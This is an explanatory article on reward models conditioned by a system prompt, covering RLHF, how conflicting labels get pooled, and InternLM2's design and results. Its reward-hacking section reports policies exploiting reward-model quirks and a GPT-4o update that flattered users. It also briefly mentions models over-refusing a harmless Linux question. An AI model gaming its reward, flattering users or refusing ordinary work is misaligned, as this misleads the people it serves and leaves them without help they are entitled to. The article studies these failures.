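# Reward models conditioned on a system prompt to steer between objectives

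## What is a reward model, and what does conditioning one mean?

A reward model is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. Given a user's query and a candidate response, it returns a score that estimates how well people would like the response. Developers use this score as the training signal for a chat model. A conditional reward model also takes a piece of text stating which preference the score should reflect, such as usefulness, safety or brevity. The same response can then score high under one condition and low under another, so one model can replace several. The best-known example comes from InternLM2, a family of open chat models from Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the models' training under the name COOL RLHF (for "conditional online").

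RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first built this kind of reward model for chat to use in that procedure.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

After pretraining, a language model can predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages and books, but this is a different skill from answering questions helpfully and safely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) closes part of the gap. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarising text. Most later work copies the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

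The first step is supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model behaves roughly like an assistant, but what it learns by imitation is limited to what the examples demonstrate, and good examples are slow to write.

So the contractors switched from writing answers to judging them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the model produced several responses, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Ranking nine responses therefore yields 36 pairs.

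In an example we will return to, a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. Reply A declines to give the dose and refers the user to a pharmacist. Reply B gives the dose and warns against exceeding it. A labeller who cares about helpfulness prefers B because it answers the question. A strict safety labeller prefers A because some people who ask about maximum doses are in danger. We first consider the case where only the helpfulness labeller has seen the pair.

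To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into next-token probabilities, and had it output a single number instead. Training then has to turn labels of the form "B beats A" into numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 about paired comparisons. It takes the probability that a person prefers one response to another to be the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

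$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here x is the query, y_w the response the labeller preferred, y_l the one the labeller rejected, and r the reward model's score. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives reply B a score of 1.5 and reply A a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick B 73% of the time. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 0.31, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together by a larger amount. The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same results, and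 a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

The 73% in this example happens to be about the rate at which the labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed. Any two of them gave the same verdict 72.6% of the time. The project's reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers they had never seen with 69.6%. Ouyang and colleagues considered these figures good, and they are for such an open-ended task, but two labellers still disagreed more than a quarter of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from carelessness or taste, and some may arise as it does in the painkiller question, where two careful people apply different standards.

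The last stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no new human labels. The chat model being trained, called the policy, receives a query and writes a response, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make responses with better scores more likely. Another model, the critic, estimates the score to expect, so that PPO reinforces a response for beating that estimate rather than for answering an easy query. PPO also keeps each adjustment small, because a large step based on noisy scores can wreck the policy.

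Small steps can still add up to a long journey, so the training also charges the policy for moving away from where it began. In place of the raw score, the policy maximises

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to the response, π_SFT(y | x) is the probability the model gave it after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the price of drifting. If β is 0.01 and the policy has raised the log-probability of some long response by 40, that response loses 0.4 points. This is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

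PPO of this kind therefore uses four models: the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the critic. Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Training since then has added rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a sum is correct, but no program of that sort can check which of two replies to a worried customer is better.

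### Reward hacking

The policy learns whatever raises the score, but the score is only an estimate of what people want. The policy can therefore raise the score without improving the behaviour the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives examples such as long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

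Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward does get better at the task it was trained on, even on new queries, but that task was the wrong one. Typically, quality rises with the score for a while, then levels off and falls as the score keeps climbing. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. The drift penalty delays this but slows training. According to Lambert, nothing removes the problem entirely, because a learned score never captures everything its designers wanted.

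On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. This is the company's own diagnosis, and no outsider has the data to test it. If it is right, a sensible-looking signal did harm by diluting another one, which is a risk for any training run meant to serve several aims.

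### Who reads the system prompt?

A system prompt is a block of text that a developer places before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight, to set the chat model's role and rules, such as "You work for a pharmacy. Keep answers short." A fixed template separates the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies, and during fine-tuning the chat model trains on many examples in which the reply fits the system prompt. System prompts can have a large effect on replies. In 2023 some chat models refused to tell users how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program), apparently because of the verb. Lambert attributes such refusals partly to the training and partly to how companies deployed the models, including their system prompts.

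A conditional reward model also takes a system prompt, but uses it to score a finished response instead of to write one. In InternLM2's design, Cai and colleagues put a conditional system prompt before the query and response only during scoring. The other three models in the PPO loop never receive this prompt, so the policy answers the painkiller question without access to the criteria used to score its reply.

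The two texts are easy to confuse because both are called system prompts and may look alike. A company that deploys the finished chat model and writes "put safety first" into its system prompt is conditioning the chat model, not a reward model. The reward model is usually no longer running by then, unless the company also uses it to pick the best of several draft replies.

Set side by side, the inputs differ by one row.

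| | Ordinary reward model | Conditional reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Condition (z) | none | "Prefer the response that is more useful to the person asking" |
| Query (x) | the question about the maximum dose | the question about the maximum dose |
| Response (y) | reply B, the figure with a warning | reply B, the figure with a warning |
| Output | one number, r(x, y) | one number, r(x, z, y) |

If the condition changes to "Prefer the response that carries less risk of harm" and everything else stays the same, an ordinary reward model's score for reply B does not change, because the model does not take the condition as input. A conditional one might score B at 1.5 and A at 0.5 under the usefulness condition, but B at 0.2 and A at 1.2 under the safety condition. (These numbers are invented.) The Bradley-Terry formula and the loss stay the same, except that r(x, z, y) replaces r(x, y).

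The training data must also change, because each preference pair now needs a condition attached. The same two replies can appear twice, with B preferred for usefulness and A preferred for safety, without the two records contradicting each other. There is some reason to expect a model to learn this distinction, because Cai and colleagues start their reward model from a chat model that has already practiced adapting to instructions during supervised fine-tuning. Experiments are needed to show whether that practice still helps when the model scores replies instead of writing them.

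The condition can name a broad field, such as safety, or state a principle. A principle is a plain-language rule for judging responses, such as "be concise". A later reward model, *RewardAnything* (2025), takes principles as its conditions.

### Three ways to serve several objectives

A developer who wants a chat model to be helpful, safe and pleasant to read has three broad options. The simplest is to collect all the labels in one dataset and train one reward model to give a single score. Someone must then tell the labellers what to do when the aims conflict. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the team really cared about. They acknowledged this difference and left the harder design decisions to future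 work. The reward model therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one used to evaluate the finished model, and its input did not indicate which order applied.

Another option is to train a separate reward model for each objective, as Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023, with one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each model then learns from labels that follow a single standard. The main objection, according to Cai and colleagues, is that the developer has to hold more models in memory and run them at every step. The developer also needs a rule for combining the two scores into one.

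The remaining option is the conditioned model, which has one set of weights and uses a text to select the objective. The three options overlap. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classes InternLM2's reward model with those that give a single number for a single response. Nearby, it lists a design that gives one number per objective and uses a small extra component (a gating layer) to weigh them according to the query. That design also keeps everything in one model and adapts to the case at hand. But anyone can read and change the sentence that conditions a model, while a developer cannot simply rewrite the gating layer's weighing, because it happens inside the network.

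A drawback of conditioning is that the reward model needs a condition before it can score a query, whereas a pooled reward model can score any query without further instructions. A person or a program must first decide, for example, whether a question about painkillers comes under usefulness or safety.

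## Why does a single unconditioned score fail when preferences conflict?

In the painkiller question, reply A declines to give the maximum dose and reply B gives it with a warning. Suppose a developer collects 100 labels on this pair, 60 from helpfulness labellers and 40 from safety labellers, and each group follows its own standard 95% of the time. The helpfulness group then prefers B in 57 labels and A in 3, while the safety group prefers B in 2 and A in 38. When the labels are pooled, B wins by 59 to 41.

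Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss on this pair is lowest when the logistic function of the score gap equals B's share of the labels. A share of p therefore calls for a gap of ln(p/(1−p)), and the pooled reward model learns

$$r(x,y_B) - r(x,y_A) = \ln\frac{0.59}{0.41} \approx 0.36$$

If each label comes with its condition, the model can fit the two groups separately. The gap is then ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ +2.94 under the usefulness condition and about −2.94 under the safety condition.

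### What the pooled score loses

Neither group in this example has a mild preference, yet the gap of 0.36 suggests a mild preference for B. A hundred labellers who shared one standard and found the replies almost equally good could have produced the same gap. The unconditioned model's average loss is 0.677 per label, barely better than the 0.693 from giving every pair even odds. The conditioned model reduces the loss to 0.199.

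Even the sign of the gap depends on how many labellers are in each group. With 40 helpfulness labellers and 60 safety labellers, A would have won 59 to 41 and the gap would have been −0.36, although neither group had changed its standard.

Reinforcement learning can then magnify this gap. Under the KL penalty described earlier, the optimal policy multiplies its starting odds of B against A by e^(gap/β). If β is 0.1 and the policy starts at even odds, a gap of 0.36 raises the odds to about 38 to 1, so the policy gives reply B 97% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow in this way. It also points out that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which here would delete the 41 dissenting labels.

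Reward models trained on real data may not keep the gap between two responses' scores small when labellers disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on two datasets with several labellers per pair. The models predicted similar gaps for pairs on which labellers disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when the training data included every individual label instead of the majority verdict.

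### The Borda rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing standard "hidden context", which it defines as any information that affects a label but does not reach the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, the instructions they followed, or a passing mood. Its main result is that when labels come from different hidden contexts, ordinary training combines them by ranking responses according to the Borda voting rule.

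A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the candidate responses. If 𝒴 is the set of candidates and P(y ≻ y′) is the share of labels that prefer y to y′, then

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y \succ y')$$

where a response's comparison with itself counts as one half. The result assumes unlimited labels on every pair and a model free to give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to any one score must leave the loss flat, and this requires

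$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

The right-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for y. It is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher r(y) always has a higher Borda score. The identity is much older than chat models, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry.

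Even with only two responses, training on preference labels can produce a different ranking from expected utility, which is a response's worth to each person averaged over everyone. Suppose B is worth 1 point more than A to the 60% who simply need an answer, and A is worth 5 points more than B to the 40% who are in danger. A is better on average, by 5 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.4 points, but B still ranks first because the labels record only which reply won.

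Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn about aid that could help them afford college.

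In both cases the majority outvotes a minority with more at stake. The Borda rule can also overrule the majority, as in a three-response case from the same paper. The first three columns of numbers show what each response is worth to three groups of people:

| | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Expected utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response P | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
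| Response Q | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Response R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

P has the highest expected utility and beats each of the others by 60 to 40, yet training ranks Q first because Q beats R by 90 to 10. If the developer removes R from the candidates, P leads Q by 0.55 to 0.45. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which others the developer sampled. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which easily produce many near-copies of one answer.

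Expected utility is not obviously a better rule than Borda. The Borda rule favours responses that few people object to, which can mean a sensible compromise or a bland one. Expected utility gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. Either way, a developer who has only comparisons cannot generally recover expected utility. Suppose one response is worth 0 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. If the second response's values were 1 and −3 instead, its average would be −1, but the labels would still split 50–50, so no training method could distinguish the two situations from those labels.

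Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda ranking still matches expected utility when the hidden influence is just random noise of the same kind on every response. Ordinary carelessness comes close to this, but a safety standard does not because it affects some responses much more than others.

Three reward models fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 show the effect in a language model. One was trained on helpfulness comparisons, one on harmlessness comparisons, and one on both. The combined model kept most of the helpfulness but lost a good part of the safety. On 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chat model into a harmful answer, the helpfulness model scored the harmful response above the safe one in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the combined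 model's accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5% for the harmlessness model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no conditioning. Their reward model outputs a range of scores for each response, and the developer ranks responses by the low end of the range. One version cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. For the painkiller pair, such a model could show that people disagree about reply B, but not which reply suits a particular user.

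### Splitting the error in two

A condition supplies that missing information, provided someone picks the right one. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound that separates the two requirements. In its setup, a user wants something specific but types a query x that expresses only part of it. Several conditions z could fill in the rest, each with probability p(z | x).

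For two given responses, let Δ_z be the true score gap under condition z, and let Δ̂_z be the reward model's estimate of it. The true overall gap Δ is the average of the Δ_z, weighted by p(z | x). The estimated gap Δ̂ is the average of the Δ̂_z, weighted by estimated probabilities p̂(z | x). With w_z short for p(z | x) and v_z for its estimate, the error is

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z \big(w_z\,\Delta_z - v_z\,\hat\Delta_z\big)$$

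Next, add and subtract the sum of w_z Δ̂_z, which combines the true probabilities with the estimated gaps. The total stays the same, but the terms now fall into two groups:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z w_z\big(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big) + \sum_z (w_z - v_z)\,\hat\Delta_z$$

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sum_z w_z\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| + \sum_z |w_z - v_z|\,|\hat\Delta_z|$$

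The first sum is the error in judging responses under the right conditions, and the second is the error from weighting the conditions wrongly. If a single condition c applies and the developer picks a single condition ĉ, the bound simplifies to

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

Suppose the person asking about painkillers is at risk, so the safety condition applies and the true gap is −2.94. The conditional reward model estimates a gap of −2.5 under safety and +2.7 under usefulness, so its error is 0.44 with the right condition and 5.64 with the wrong one. The pooled model estimates +0.36, an error of about 3.3. For this query, a conditional reward model given the wrong condition does worse than one with no condition.

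Conditioning turns part of the preference problem into routing, which means deciding which condition applies to each query. If the reward model judges well under every condition, routing is the only task left. Suppose real queries follow the same 60–40 mix as the labels. A developer who always chooses usefulness will then be right 60% of the time and will rank B first every time, as the pooled model does. For pairs like this one, conditioning improves the ranking only if routing picks the right condition more than 60% of the time.

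The difficulty of routing, or choosing the condition, depends on how detailed the conditions are. With no condition, all the error comes from judging. If the condition were "the preferred response is reply B", judging would be trivial, but choosing the condition would be as hard as answering the query. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. They suggest that, for ambiguous queries, labellers' time may be better spent specifying the condition than ranking more responses.

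The bound gives only an upper limit on the error, so it does not prove that a conditioned model will beat a pooled one. It also takes expected utility as its target, and averaging gaps across conditions makes sense only if they share a scale, which Bradley-Terry gaps are not guaranteed to do. The figures of +2.94 and −2.94 both come from labellers who were 95% consistent, and they do not measure whether a missing answer matters as much as an overdose.

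### Where a condition adds nothing

If a reply C gives the wrong dose, helpfulness and safety labellers both prefer B to C. The model can then rank this pair correctly under either condition, so a routing mistake does no harm. A condition may still change the gap between the two scores, but it changes the ranking only where the labels reverse. Pitis and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Adding the condition raised one reward model's accuracy from 52.3% to 87.6% on pairs built so that the preference reverses with the condition, but only from 88.8% to 91.0% on a dataset where the condition rarely mattered.

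A reward model may not need a written condition even when its labels follow different standards, because the query can reveal which standard applies. In the original data for Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, most helpfulness prompts were harmless requests, while most harmlessness prompts tried to provoke bad behaviour. Reward models trained on the combined data could recognise the type of prompt and apply the matching standard. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective. Their 25.1% figure therefore comes from a harder mixture than the original data. A written condition is most useful for queries like the painkiller question, where the wording fits both standards.

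### Disagreement without a hidden criterion

Pitis and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only about 65% between human annotators as evidence that preference queries are ambiguous. One of their two sources is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 expert-level labellers, mostly graduate students, compared chat responses. Pairs of labellers agreed 63% of the time on the first turn of a conversation and 67% on the second. These figures count a tie as a third possible verdict, so chance agreement is 33%. Without ties, agreement rises to 81% and 82%, against 50% by chance, so much of the disagreement was over whether either response was better.

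We also can't tell from an agreement rate alone why labellers disagree. Two labellers would agree 65% of the time if everyone shared one standard and each picked the better response 77% of the time. They would also agree 65% of the time if nobody made mistakes but 77% of labellers followed one standard and 23% followed the opposite one. Conditioning on the standard would resolve every disagreement in the second case but none in the first.

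One way to tell them apart is to ask the same people twice, because people who apply a fixed standard without mistakes should repeat their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 58.6% of those where their first preference had been slight. The sample is tiny and the study concerned how chat models use stored information about a user, so the figures may not apply to other preference data. Still, they suggest that a good share of disagreement can come from people changing their own answers.

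Zhang and colleagues read pairs on which labellers had disagreed to find out why. In their two datasets, verbosity played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, and formatting in 20% and 32%. A developer could write conditions for both. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, often because they were hard to spot or because labellers weighed them differently, and a condition cannot help a labeller who has missed an error. The researchers concluded that individual preferences influence more than 75% of disagreements, but they had excluded pairs on which every labeller reported a tie or only a slight preference, where noise is most likely.

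Some labels may not reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever was in front of them. The paper distinguishes these cases from ones where labellers interpret the same word differently, such as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A more precise condition could separate those two readings, but it cannot supply an opinion that a labeller never had. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

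## How did InternLM2 build its conditional reward model?

InternLM2's reward model has to score poems, code and answers to dangerous questions, which people judge by very different standards. Cai and colleagues wanted one model to handle all of them, partly because helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, as in the painkiller question. They also wanted the model to reward correct multi-step reasoning.

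Cai and colleagues' other reason is that separate reward models would take more computing time and memory. All four models in InternLM2's reinforcement learning, including the reward model, have the same number of parameters, so at two bytes per parameter, each additional reward model for the 20-billion-parameter chat model would need about 40 gigabytes of memory. A developer with one reward model per field could save computing time by running only the relevant one on each response, but would still have to store them all. Cai and colleagues don't report how much time or memory their single model saved.

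### From chat model to scorer

The reward model began as InternLM2's chat model after supervised fine-tuning on 10 million examples of conversation, mathematics, code and other tasks. As in InstructGPT, a layer with a single output replaced the one that predicts the next token. Cai and colleagues gave this new linear layer random starting weights and added a special token to the end of each sequence. The output at that token is the score:

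$$r(x,z,y) = w \cdot h(z,x,y)$$

Here h is a list of a few thousand numbers that represents the network's internal state at the special token, and w is the list of weights in the new layer. Lambert says reward models commonly use nearly the same arrangement, but usually take the score from the ordinary end-of-sequence token.

In this kind of network, the state at each token depends on the tokens before it. The condition comes first, so it can affect how the model represents every word of the response. The weights w are the same for all conditions, so a new condition can change the score only by changing h. To add an objective in InternLM2's design, a developer writes a new condition and supplies preference pairs for it, whereas a reward model with one output per objective needs another output with its own w.

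The training set contained up to 2.4 million preference pairs from dialogue, article writing, poetry, summarisation, coding, mathematics and formatted output. According to InternLM's Hugging Face model card for the 7-billion-parameter version, the data is in English and Chinese and combines human annotation with AI-generated samples. Neither document breaks the total down by field, so we don't know how many of the pairs concern safety.

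Each pair's system prompt depends on its field, so poetry and mathematics pairs have different prompts. Cai and colleagues do not describe any pair that appears under two prompts with opposite labels, as the painkiller replies do in the earlier example. If the data has no such pairs, each prompt always accompanies the same kind of query, and the model could learn to use the prompt as the name of a dataset rather than follow it as an instruction about how to judge.

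### The wording of the prompts

It would be easier to tell which of these the model learned if the prompts were public. The text of the technical report does not quote any conditional system prompt. The appendix reproduces benchmark prompts and a general prompt for the chat model, which begins "You are InternLM2-Chat, a harmless AI assistant", but none of the reward model's conditional prompts.

The laboratory's open-source training toolkit, XTuner, does not fill the gap in the laboratory's documentation. XTuner's guide to preparing preference data, *偏好数据集*, allows a system message in each training example, but the only one it writes out is "You are a helpful assistant." The basic scoring example on the 7-billion-parameter model's card gives the reward model a user's question and a reply, with no system prompt. The test input in LightLLM's *reward model* instructions, for running the released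 model on a server, also has no system prompt, only a question, a reply and the special token.

Another example on the model card does include a system prompt. It generates ten drafts of an article and uses the reward model to pick the best. The chat model's system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant.", and the code keeps it when the reward model scores the drafts. The reward model therefore receives the chat model's role description where it received a scoring standard during reinforcement learning. A pharmacy that adapted the code would put its own instructions to the chat model where the reward model's training data had a condition. The card does not explain how this would affect the scores.

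Without the wording of the original system prompts, outside researchers cannot use them with the released models. They can write their own, such as "Judge these replies by their safety", but they cannot check whether these resemble any used in training. They also cannot tell whether the original prompts described a standard in detail or only named a field, such as summarisation.

### A loss that discounts easy pairs

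A large mixed dataset contains many pairs that a reward model soon learns to rank, such as a fluent answer against a garbled one. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss still rewards the model for becoming more certain about them. To reduce this effect, Cai and colleagues adapted focal loss, a 2017 method from image recognition. If P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the labeller's choice, the focal ranking loss is

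$$L_{\text{ranking}} = -\Big(1 - 2\max\big(0,\ P - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)^{\gamma}\log P$$

The logarithm is the ordinary loss, and the expression before it is a discount factor. If the model ranks the pair wrongly, P is below one half, so the maximum is zero, the factor is 1 and the pair counts in full. If the model ranks the pair correctly, the factor shrinks towards zero as P approaches 1. The exponent γ controls how quickly the factor shrinks, and Cai and colleagues set it to 2.

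| Probability given to the labeller's choice | Ordinary loss | Discount factor | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0004 | 0.000004 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1 | 2.30 |

Suppose the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.9 in 900 easy pairs and 0.4 in 100 hard pairs, which it ranks incorrectly. Under the ordinary loss, the easy pairs contribute a total of 95 and the hard pairs 92. The focal loss reduces the easy pairs' total to about 4 and leaves the hard pairs' total at 92.

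The focal loss gives hard pairs a larger share of the total loss, which helps if they are hard because they involve fine distinctions. But some are hard because a labeller made a mistake, and those pairs get a larger share too. Cai and colleagues report no comparison between the focal loss and the ordinary one, so the size of either effect is unknown.

The focal loss also changes what the score gap means, which the technical report does not discuss. Under the ordinary loss, the predicted probability settles at the share of labels that favour a response. Suppose a share s of the labels prefer reply B, and the model gives B a probability P above one half. The labels for B then receive the discount, while the labels for A count as wrong predictions and do not. With γ = 2, the average loss is

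$$-4s(1-P)^2\log P - (1-s)\log(1-P)$$

The focal loss shrinks the gap when labellers nearly all agree and widens it when they are closely divided. When 95% of labels prefer B, the focal loss is lowest at a probability of about 0.84, which corresponds to a gap of 1.68, compared with 2.94 under the ordinary loss. For the pooled painkiller labels, which split 59 to 41, it is lowest at about 0.65, so the gap grows from 0.36 to 0.61. Even when labels split exactly in half, the focal loss is lowest when the model gives one of the two replies a probability of about 0.61.

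A gap of 1 in InternLM2's scores therefore does not mean, as it did in the Bradley-Terry example, that 73% of labellers would prefer the higher-scoring reply. The result that ordinary training ranks responses by the Borda rule does not strictly apply either, because its proof uses the ordinary loss.

### Keeping scores between −5 and 5

The ranking loss does not fix the overall level of the scores, so Cai and colleagues added a penalty on each score s to limit the range:

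$$L_{\text{penalty}} = -\big(\log(s+5) + \log(5-s)\big)$$

This is a logarithmic barrier. It is lowest at a score of 0 and rises without limit as the score approaches −5 or 5. The full loss adds the two parts, with λ set to 0.02 on the basis of preliminary experiments:

$$L = L_{\text{ranking}} + \lambda L_{\text{penalty}}$$

With such a small weight, the barrier has little effect on most scores. Moving a score from 0 to 4 adds only 0.02 to the loss. The barrier's slope, which is 0.02 × 2s/(25 − s²) after weighting, stops a score from crossing it. It is about 0.02 at a score of 4, 0.2 at 4.9 and 2 at 4.99. The slope of the ranking loss never exceeds about 1.2, so the barrier's slope exceeds it before the score reaches 5. The formula is undefined outside the range, so training must begin with scores inside it.

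The limits still allow very confident predictions, since two scores can differ by almost 10, which corresponds to a probability of 99.995%.

The barrier keeps scores in a fixed range so that developers don't have to retune PPO for each new reward model. In the earlier example of the KL penalty, a response lost 0.4 points because the policy had drifted. That penalty is noticeable if typical scores differ by 1 point, but trivial if they differ by 10. InternLM2's developers updated the reward model over several rounds of reinforcement learning, and the fixed range let them keep the same PPO settings. The barrier does not guarantee that a score of 2 for a poem means the same as a score of 2 for a safety question.

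The remaining settings are conventional. Cai and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser with a weight decay of 0.01, and lowered the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.000005 along a cosine curve. They trained for one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. They fixed the batch size at 16,384 tokens instead of a set number of pairs, so that they didn't have to fill out shorter pairs with blank tokens. Each sequence could have up to 8,192 tokens, so one pair with two sequences of that length would fill a batch.

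### Results with and without the prompts

To measure the effect of the prompts, Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on data from a mix of fields, once with conditional prompts and once without. They tested both versions on public comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, summaries, Reddit replies and solutions to mathematics problems. They report precision, which here appears to mean the percentage of pairs the model ranked correctly.

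| Test set | Without prompts | With prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful (base) | 73.26 | 75.10 | 1.84 |
| Anthropic, helpful (online) | 64.45 | 66.98 | 2.53 |
| Anthropic, harmless (base) | 72.48 | 73.19 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI summaries | 68.25 | 75.37 | 7.12 |
| Stanford SHP (Reddit replies) | 69.24 | 75.76 | 6.52 |
| PRM800K (mathematics) | 72.11 | 77.18 | 5.07 |

The version with prompts did better on all six test sets, by an average of 4 points. Cai and colleagues describe the difference as significant but report no error bars or repeated runs. If the harmlessness test had 2,000 pairs, the standard error of a score near 73% would be about 1 point, so the 0.71-point gain on that test could easily be chance. The gains on summaries, Reddit replies and mathematics are larger and less likely to be chance.

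The prompts thus helped least with the conflict that Cai and colleagues used to justify them, probably because the query often reveals which standard applies, as in the original jailbreak data described earlier. Training on both kinds of data probably accounts for most of the model's ability to handle this conflict. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model from another team, ranked only 37.02% of the harmlessness pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. InternLM2's model reached 72.48% without the prompts. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in size and training data, but the gap is about 50 times the gain from the prompts.

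The larger gains elsewhere have at least two possible explanations. The prompts may have described useful standards for judging a summary or a proof, or they may have indicated which dataset a pair resembled, so that the model could favor what Reddit voters like in Reddit replies and look for errors in mathematics. Running the same pairs under the wrong prompt would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that follows its prompt should change some of its rankings. Cai and colleagues do not report such a test. They also do not state whether the training data included other pairs from these public datasets. If it did, the names of datasets would be especially useful to the model.

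Cai and colleagues also claim that the design handles contradictory preferences in one model "without sacrificing accuracy". Their experiment compares the conditioned model with a single unconditioned model, so it supports a narrower claim, that prompts make a reward model trained on mixed data more accurate. A natural test of the broader claim would compare the conditioned model with separate reward models of the same size, each trained on its own field. They also describe the model as dynamically dividing its attention among preferences, but they do not measure anything inside the network that would confirm this.

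### The released models

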